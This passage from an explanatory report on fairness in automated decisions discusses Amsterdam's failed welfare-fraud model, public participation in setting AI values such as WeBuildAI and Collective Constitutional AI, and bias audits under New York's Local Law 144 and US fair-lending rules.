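The lower base rate does not explain why Dutch applicants became the disadvantaged group in the pilot. In the earlier example, reweighting gives both groups a false positive share of 15 percent, but the model still flags 28 percent of innocent Dutch applicants and 37 percent of innocent non-Dutch ones. If those two rates stayed the same and only 7 percent of each group were worth investigating, the false positive shares would be 26 percent for Dutch applicants and 35 percent for non-Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants would again be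 worse off. The population may have changed in other ways. For example, a variable such as the number of addresses might have predicted problems differently among new applicants than among people whom caseworkers already suspected.

The labels are another possible cause, because staff decided which flags were wrong. If they confirmed flags more readily for foreign applicants, the recorded mistakes would be concentrated among Dutch applicants even if the model treated both groups alike. That would fit both the pilot results and the bias that the city found in its caseworkers' decisions. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study, found that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the outcome is more common, but may correct harm when labels miss many of a group's true cases. The right correction therefore depends on how the labels are wrong, and no one can determine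 that from records of staff judgements alone.

Chance may also have contributed to the 22 percent difference between women and men, for which Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error. Assuming half of the 1,600 applicants were women, if the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, the gap of 2.2 points would have a margin of error of about 3 points, and chance could easily explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men and 36.6 percent of the women, the gap of 6.6 points would have a margin of error of less than 5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

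The bias the city set out to correct was also uncertain. All four published percentages fit a group of as few as 345 non-Dutch applicants, 61 of them wrongly flagged. In a group that small, the 4-point difference in the false positive share could be due to chance, though the 18-point difference in false positive rates almost certainly is not. If part of the original gap was due to chance, correcting all of it would have tilted the model against Dutch applicants. This might explain the reversal by nationality. It would not explain the reversal by sex, because the team had not reweighted for sex and the model still wrongly flagged men more often after the correction.

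The journalists' data are not enough to show which of these explanations is correct. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' code themselves and returned only totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. However, the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test records, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says they did. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced them, so the city had no human results from those months for comparison.

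### What people learned from it

Despite the results, De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine Smart Check, because the city could not "definitely" say that it was not discriminating. A year at the same pace would have brought about 6,400 applications and halved the margins of error. But the city could have collected that evidence without acting on the model's flags, by repeating the earlier trial, in which staff checked flagged applications with no consequences for anyone.

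Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The model's performance was a better reason to stop, because it led to more people being investigated without finding problems more reliably. Even an unbiased version with those results would have been of little use to applicants or the city.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project was a bad idea from the start. He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it cannot predict. That objection fits bail decisions better than Smart Check, which estimated whether an application already submitted contained errors. He made a stronger point when he wrote to officials that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.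 The pilot was too small to test this. Dividing 1,600 people by sex, nationality, parenthood and two age bands gives 16 groups of about 100 on average, and the totals the city shared covered only one characteristic at a time.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

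Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected to how the decision was made. Councillors first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development and in the month the pilot was originally due to begin. The city later estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, and IJmker suggested the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents personally. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's own guidance for developers, had warned that "structural bias is a social issue first and a technical issue second".

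Amsterdam did far more than most cities to make its welfare model fair, and Lighthouse Reports says it followed every piece of advice on responsible AI. But the city used a threshold unsuited to ordinary applicants, never tested for bias against parents, and went ahead over the objections of the people the model would assess. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that no city could build a fair welfare model, and better evidence that passing a bias test on past records does not guarantee fair results in use.

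### Amsterdam since the pilot

Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a mid-2024 draft letter to the council, announced a new pilot that would add random checks to the usual checks on suspicious cases. Random checks would show how often people who raise no suspicion have made mistakes, which neither Smart Check's training data nor its pilot could reveal. The letter also notes that the welfare department does not record applicants' religion or origin, so bias on those grounds will stay hard to measure.

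Inconsistent human decisions are also a national issue. In August 2026, the Dutch minister for work and participation, Aartsen (2026), answered parliamentary questions about a news report that said officials treat welfare applicants unequally. The minister said that municipalities are responsible for their own application procedures and that the law leaves room to consider each person's needs.

Amsterdam has also softened the possible consequences of an investigation. Dutch law treats every failure to report relevant information as fraud, but under the City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024), the city treats a failure as fraud only if it was deliberate and intended to misuse the benefit. This protects people who make honest mistakes, whether software or a caseworker selects them for investigation.

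The city still uses algorithms for people on low incomes. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, it has used one since July 2025 to identify requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision. De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The tax tool comes closer to that than Smart Check did, but it helps only people who have already asked for relief.

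## Experiments in letting the public choose the values

Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients about its welfare model, then went ahead with it despite the council's objections. Some research teams have given ordinary people more direct influence over what a system does. Participants in their experiments have trained models to vote on their behalf, written rules for a chatbot, and chosen a principle for an AI assistant before learning whom it would help.

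### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, is the best-known method for working out which values a system should serve. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) uses Friedman's definition of values as the things people consider important or good in life. Designers using the method move back and forth between its conceptual, empirical and technical parts.

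Suppose the welfare office applies value sensitive design to the software that chooses which claims to check. In the conceptual part, designers list the people the software affects and the values at stake for each. They distinguish direct parties, who use the software, from indirect parties, who live with the results. The caseworkers are direct parties. The claimants are indirect parties because they never use the software, even though they have the most to lose. In the empirical part, designers interview and observe both groups. They might learn that claimants can cope with a letter asking for documents but dread a frozen payment. In the technical part, they examine how particular features help or hinder these values. They might then change the software so that payments on flagged claims are frozen only if a second official agrees.

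*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) made the same distinction in a study of Avola, software that a city uses to carry out its policies. Municipal staff took part as direct stakeholders, and ombudsmen and civil society groups as indirect ones, because they protect residents from administrative harm.

Value-sensitive design reveals conflicts between values but does not settle them. Checking bank records automatically might reduce wrongful flags, but it would also expose every claimant's spending, so someone still has to choose between accuracy and privacy. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to pick one value and sketch an AI product around it. The designers were better at noticing what could go wrong than at saying what would fulfil the value. In *Developing an AI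 Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) made a set of cards that designers place side by side to expose conflicts between values and harms. Designers said the cards made them reflect, but 12 interviews and a survey of 30 people cannot show whether their products became less harmful.

Noticing a problem may also change nothing. Wong describes Francine, who worked for a large software company and learned that one of its clients was involved in harming migrant families at borders. She and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to helping this client, but management hired an outside contractor to do the work instead. Francine had already identified the problem, so she needed some power over the decision rather than a better method for identifying values.

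### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and has volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers handled so many donations that they often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the food. Sending more to poorer areas could mean longer drives. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm that would balance the needs of poorer areas against the length of the drives.

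The researchers built a separate model for each participant: 3 of the charity's staff, 8 employees of recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. (One volunteer model represented a couple.) Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, the date of their last donation and a few other facts. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact:

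u(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ,

where the x's are the facts about a recipient and the β's are the person's weights. The calculation assumes that people are not perfectly consistent. If each judgement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, a person will choose x over y with probability Φ((u(x) − u(y))/√2), so a recipient that scores one point higher wins 76 percent of the time.

Participants could also write their own points system. Of the 15 who compared theirs with the model that had learned from their answers, 10 preferred the learned model. The format of the questions sometimes affected what people seemed to value. One staff member favoured poorer areas when writing rules but short journeys when comparing cases, a task that reminded her of her daily work. Another participant kept his written rules because he thought a policy should follow from principles, although they predicted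 only 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 percent. Lindblom argued that people discover their values by comparing concrete options, which fits the staff member's experience. Her experience also means that whoever designs the questions can influence the answers.

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The Borda rule then combines the rankings by giving m − 1 points to the first of the m organisations on each list, m − 2 to the next, and none to the last. Almost all participants wanted some groups to have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. This gave each staff member about 15 votes out of 100 and each employee of a recipient organisation 3. A dispatcher makes the final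 choice from the top twelve organisations.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. A Gini index of 0 means every organisation receives the same number of donations, and 100 means one receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

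The algorithm did better on both aims, but the test cannot show that participation was the reason. Any software that searches hundreds of organisations might find closer and more neglected ones than a busy dispatcher remembers. A better test would include an algorithm that engineers wrote without consulting anyone. The simulation also included only some of the practical limits dispatchers face, and the charity had not yet started using the algorithm.

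Participation had other benefits. Staff discovered that they disagreed with one another about which organisations to favour, and that volunteers cared less about short drives than staff had assumed. Most participants came to trust the charity more, but one volunteer trusted it less because she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity lacked these recipients' contact details and that the recipients had no experience of how deliveries work, so pantry employees spoke for them. All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. The researchers planned to recruit more widely next time.

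### How the counting rule changes the result

Different ways of counting the same opinions can lead to different decisions. Suppose three claimants must choose how the welfare office will contact everyone about missing documents. Ada and Ben rank the options app, phone, letter, home visit. Chris cannot use the app and ranks them phone, letter, home visit, app. All three also score each option out of 10.

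| | App | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's score | 10 | 6 |
| Ben's score | 10 | 6 |
| Chris's score | 0 | 7 |
| First choices | 2 | 1 |
| Average score | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 6 |

If the office counts first choices or averages the scores, it picks the app, and Chris cannot reply. If it uses the Borda rule, or chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, it picks the phone. But the Borda rule protects Chris only because the list happened to include letters and home visits, which were nobody's first choice. If the office had offered just the app and the phone, the app would have won by two points to one. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some control over the outcome.

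Developers of language models often use comparisons in another way. People say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns to give preferred answers higher scores. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

where r is the reward. If the choices of Ada, Ben and Chris go into one pool, the app wins two thirds of its comparisons with the phone, which gives it a reward about 0.69 higher. A system that always seeks the highest reward will then choose the app every time, instead of two times in three. Pooling turns a majority's preference into everyone's rule.

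*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method in which each participant controls part of a virtual budget, so a minority can fund some of what it wants. Participants help set the method's parameters before it runs, and afterwards they get a receipt showing how their share was spent. A single rule for everyone cannot be divided this way, but many decisions do not need one. For example, the welfare office could ask each claimant how they prefer to be contacted.

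### A chatbot constitution written by the public

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than thousands of separate comparisons. The AI company Anthropic trains its models with a list of such principles, which it calls a constitution. In this method, a model produces pairs of answers, an AI system judges which answer in each pair fits the principles better, and those judgements supply the reward for further training.

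In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the list. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, income and region. They could not set a quota for race because the survey company did not track it, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after at least 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed statements that were repetitive, unclear, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

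To avoid simple majority rule, software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement s then received a score for agreement across the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

If 90 percent of one group and 45 percent of a group half its size agree with a statement, three quarters of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.41. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

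The formula protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough to form their own group. Suppose 10 percent of the people in each of two groups are disabled and all of them reject a statement, while 95 percent of everyone else accepts it. Agreement is 85.5 percent in both groups, so the score is 0.73 and the statement passes. In practice the participants were sympathetic to disabled people, and the public constitution put more emphasis on accessibility for them than Anthropic's did. It also put more emphasis on objectivity. About half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions.

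The researchers reworded the statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found them equally helpful but considered the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. Its lead of 22 points on the Elo rating scale means that raters would prefer it in about 53 percent of comparisons.

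The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test called BBQ, including disability. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer. For example, a story might mention an old man and a young man, then ask which of them struggled with a computer. A biased model picks the old man, although the correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Huang and colleagues also found that the public's model declined more often to give political opinions. A general tendency to avoid taking sides could explain part of its better BBQ scores, and so could chance differences between two training runs. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how the model would treat real applicants. Models that seem fair in a simple hiring test can become biased when the prompt is more realistic.

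Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow particular principles. The researchers also left it to the model, rather than the public, to resolve conflicts between principles. Such conflicts arise constantly when a system makes decisions about people. Nearly everyone might agree that a welfare office should catch fraud and leave honest people alone, but that agreement does not determine how many honest people it may investigate.

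### Choosing without knowing one's own position

The philosopher John Rawls suggested that people would choose fair principles for society if they did not know what position they would have in it. He called this condition the veil of ignorance and predicted that people behind it would give priority to the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom.

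Each participant joined a game in which four players harvested trees from separate fields, some with many trees and some with few. Players who harvested more trees earned a larger bonus. The participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant: "Collect as many trees as possible", which led it to help players with rich fields, or "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged", which led it to help those with poor fields. About half the participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others learned it afterwards.

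People behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged more often than informed participants did in four of the five studies. In the second study, with 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. If half of the informed participants had chosen that principle, for example, 72 percent of those behind the veil would have chosen it. The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people had chosen to help the disadvantaged, had benefited from it, and now stood to lose. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of the informed participants.

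The effect disappeared in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. Uncertainty about one's own position therefore doesn't seem enough to produce the effect, and the word "disadvantaged" in the descriptions may have encouraged people to think about fairness. Weidinger and colleagues also report that mentions of fairness predicted participants' choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a decision made for other reasons.

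In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, the researchers described the work as a proof of concept. Participants played for a bonus of £1.50, chose between only two principles, and were not told that the other players were computer programs. Participants in the fourth study did know this, and they still favoured the disadvantaged more often behind the veil. The game could hide which field a person would get, but a city using the method could not hide residents' race, sex or income from them. It would have to ask them to imagine not knowing these things, which Weidinger and colleagues did not test.

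### What developers have adopted

OpenAI, which publishes written rules for its models called the Model Spec, asked the public about them in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several difficult prompts. OpenAI chose the prompts and the answers, and participants had to be able to read English. A language model then ranked the same answers based on the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time and differed mostly on political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories.

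The 80 percent figure probably overstates support for the rules. Participants did not review the Model Spec. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. The company also acknowledges that the model that ranked the answers had been trained on earlier human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned some disagreements into proposals, and its internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidance on political content. But it rejected requests to allow custom political content and erotica because of the risks, according to *Positive Alignment* (2026). OpenAI reasonably argued that people who judge one answer at a time cannot see dangers such as mass political manipulation. It could have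 explained those dangers to the participants and asked again, but it did not, and it did not check its final proposals with them.

In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from its experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Such changes are small, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that developers have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. More recent work is largely plans. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens continually revise the constitution of a national AI model. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combines models from many contributors. These models could one day vote by the Borda rule, as the food charity's models did, but for now the researchers run the whole system.

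Companies can also change a model's behaviour after the public has given its views, by editing the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, which take precedence over users' requests. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe how xAI added and removed instructions about political correctness for its chatbot Grok several times within a week in July 2025. In their survey of 109 users, most wanted to know what such instructions contain and to have some control over them. Privacy and freedom from bias were among the values respondents cared about most.

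### Majorities, rights and the power to refuse

A representative sample of the public is not always the right group to ask. If 3 percent of adults in a city receive welfare, a sample of 1,000 will include about 30 recipients, and the other 970 people can easily outvote them on how the city should investigate welfare recipients. The food charity instead gave votes to the groups involved in its work, but someone had to decide which groups to include and how much weight each should get. Neither approach guarantees a voice to the people with the most at stake unless the organisers deliberately recruit them.

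A majority can also vote for discrimination because it benefits from it. Suppose an office checks 100 of its 10,000 claimants each year, and 8,000 of the claimants are citizens.

| | Citizens' risk of a check | Non-citizens' risk of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 1% | 1% |
| Half of all checks reserved for non-citizens | 0.63% | 2.5% |

The discriminatory rule lowers the risk for 80 percent of claimants, so it could easily win a vote. A veil of ignorance would not necessarily prevent this. Someone who did not know whether they were a citizen would have a 1 percent chance of a check under either rule, and would reject the discriminatory one only if they cared about fairness or about the worst position they might end up in.

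Rights are a more reliable safeguard against discriminatory votes because they take discriminatory options off the ballot. The Dutch regulator found that scoring benefit applicants by nationality was discriminatory, and a referendum in favour of the model would not have changed that. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting votes by "public reason", meaning that an algorithm's behaviour must rest on principles that everyone could accept. They do not settle who would set the limits. A developer could dismiss any unwelcome result as too risky, so courts and legislatures are better placed to set them. Public votes are most useful for the many lawful choices that rights leave open, such as whether a welfare office should spend its time finding overpayments or underpayments.

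Supporters of participation want the public to do more than vote on a developer's questions. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, argue that people who live with an AI system should help to conceive, train, deploy and revise it. They draw on Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers and researchers jointly planned how to bring new technology into the workplace. Those workers had strong unions, which chatbot users and welfare claimants usually lack. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community can afford to train the largest models, so they concentrate on the systems that organisations build on top of them. This focus suits automated decisions, because an employer or a welfare office chooses its own data, rules and penalties even when it buys the underlying model.

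Earlier studies found that most participation projects only inform or consult people, often after designers have made the main decisions. Critics call this "participation washing" when it makes a project look democratic without giving anyone power. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that repeated consultations without visible results may cause fatigue, which can discourage people from taking part again.

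*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists the stages at which a group could make collective decisions about an AI system, including choosing data and labels and setting its goals. The first is whether to build the system at all. The public did not get to decide that in the OpenAI or Anthropic projects, and welfare recipients in Amsterdam could object to the city's welfare model but not veto it. A vote on whether to launch such a model, or on whether a flag may stop someone's payments, would give claimants more control over their lives than ranking a chatbot's answers.

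## Audits, impact assessments and the law in practice

Some laws require organisations to look for discrimination in their automated systems. An organisation may have to publish a statistic, write an assessment before launch, or show its tests to a government inspector. Few of these duties have been in force for long, and in 2026 governments repealed, postponed or weakened several of them.

### Ways of checking a system

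A bias audit compares a system's results across groups, usually with data from past decisions. An impact assessment, written before launch, describes whom the system could harm and what its owner will do about it. Other tests examine the system in the workplace where people will use it, and monitoring repeats the measurements after launch.

Audits and impact assessments involve value judgements. An auditor who reports results by race and sex but not by disability has decided which disadvantages the audit will show. A welfare office that lists wrongly frozen payments as a harm in its impact assessment will plan different safeguards from one that lists only lost public money.

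Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how to fit a test to its setting. Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank job applicants and a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about them. The evaluators first ask staff, managers and the people affected what matters to them, then turn each answer into something they can observe. If managers worry that recruiters will rely on the tool too much, the evaluators could count how often recruiters open applications from the bottom half of the list. Busy recruiters may read only the first few names, so the order of the list can decide who gets an interview even if nobody looks at the scores. A test of the model alone would not detect this effect. The method is a proposal and has not yet been shown to find more problems.

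Monitoring matters because a system can pass tests on past records and still fail in use, as Amsterdam's welfare model did. But monitoring needs enough cases to be informative. Suppose a hiring tool gives everyone a 40 percent chance of advancing, and 50 people from each of two groups apply every month. In about a third of months, chance alone will push one group's rate below four fifths of the other's. With 1,000 applicants from each group, this would almost never happen.

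### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial systems. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, requires auditors to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Each group then gets an impact ratio:

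impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible disparate impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool unless another law prevented it.

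| Tool | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Lottery | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Tool that rejects few people | 98 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.82 |

A lottery gets a perfect ratio even though it does not measure who can do the job. The law does not require evidence that a tool predicts job performance, and Narayanan makes the same complaint about bias audits in general. The tool in the last row has a better ratio than the tool in the first row, yet it rejects ten times as many women as men.

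Many tools give scores instead of a yes or no, so auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The ratio of the two shares is 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, conclude that the measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution of scores.

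Auditors also have to leave out applicants whose race or sex they do not know. Suppose that 40 of 100 women advanced, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's true selection rate would lie somewhere between

40/(100 + 50) = 27% and (40 + 50)/(100 + 50) = 60%,

depending on how many of the 50 advanced. With men at 50 percent, the women's ratio could be as low as 0.53, or women could be the group selected more often. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing people, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumes all the missing people belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

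The rules also let a vendor combine data from many employers in one audit. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, show how much this can hide. They analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Among applicants who stated their race, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They also examined each position separately, because they read the federal guidelines as applying to each position. In about one in ten of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to these positions. The gaps were present even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model.

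An audit of one employer's tool also cannot show whether the same people are being rejected by every employer. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics were not recommended for any of them. If each application had independently had the average 42 percent chance of rejection, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers. The study did not test whether the games predict how well people do their jobs.

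### What employers did about the law

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. The employer decides whether any of these is true, so two employers can use the same product and have different duties. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

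Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing one. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, whereas a poor impact ratio could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination claim. Some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This may have spared applicants a biased product or returned them to recruiters whose decisions nobody audits.

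By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 published reports. Some relied on invented data, including applicant scores from a random number generator. In an earlier and smaller set of audits, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, this is compatible with the finding that 53 percent of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found a follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

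The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The comptroller also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of them never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. In November 2026 another law firm, WilmerHale, told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

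These studies measured compliance, and none can show whether hiring in New York became fairer. Hardly any audits from before the law exist for comparison.

### Lenders and their examiners

For about fifty years, American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate, and they have used statistical models for most of that time. Black and colleagues' interviews suggest that this duty has changed what companies do more than New York's law has. Every interviewee at a lender subject to this duty described a team responsible for fair lending, and nearly all believed that they had to test their models for discrimination.

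Interviewees gave most of the credit to examinations, in which regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can inspect a lender's practices without waiting for a complaint. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, acts almost entirely on complaints, and New York's department has also relied on them. Complaints are a poor way to police software, because rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them. One lender's lawyer said the company worried more about examiners than about lawsuits. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing in it and thought insurers would not test unless they had to.

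Examinations made lenders test their models, but did not ensure that they tested well. According to one engineer, lenders mostly looked at race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers more characteristics. One lender considered a model low-risk if the default rates it predicted for each group were no further apart than in the past, a check that cannot find problems in the past records themselves. Another often skipped statistical tests on ordinary credit models, partly because its staff were not sure what they would change. Regulators gave little guidance on how to measure a disparity or how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. Some lenders used this freedom to try better methods, while others concentrated on writing justifications for the disparities they had found.

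Outsiders cannot easily audit lenders for discrimination. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) explains that researchers and regulators rarely have all the information a lender used. If they adjust approval rates for only some of it, they may overstate or understate discrimination.

Black and colleagues did not measure whether disparities shrank, and they interviewed nobody from smaller lenders. But enforcement seems able to change decisions as well as paperwork. After American banks settled claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, they turned down fewer Black mortgage applicants.

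### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Oversight that depends on examiners' discretion is easy to end. In 2025 the CFPB wrote in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based only on statistics, which Black and colleagues say essentially ended its reviews of disparate impact. President Trump then signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed this liability from Regulation B, which implements the federal law on equal credit (National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026)).

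The administration argues that a difference in outcomes does not show discrimination, and that people with equal opportunities may still get different results. It also argues that fear of lawsuits pushes companies to balance their results by race. That would itself be unequal treatment, and the order suggests that this makes disparate-impact liability unconstitutional. Lawyers at one firm described the new lending rule as a return to the statute's literal text, according to Forbes' *New Fair-Lending Rule Leaves AI Mortgage Lenders Exposed This July* (2026). Jesse Van Tol, head of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, called the rule "a major step back".

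The critics have a good case about software, because most discrimination by software is unintended. A law that banned only intentional discrimination would miss most of these cases, and would give developers a reason not to check their results by race.

The interviews by Black and colleagues also offer little support for the worry about racial balancing, since many lenders withhold data on race from their modellers and resist any loss of accuracy. The doctrine does not require equal results either, because it allows disparities that a lender can justify. Employers, however, may respond differently to the threat of lawsuits.

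The retreat changes what federal agencies do, but it does not repeal the statutes, and rejected applicants can still sue. Courts have consistently read the equal credit law as covering disparate impact, and in 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main law on job discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 nevertheless argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII.

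### Mobley v. Workday

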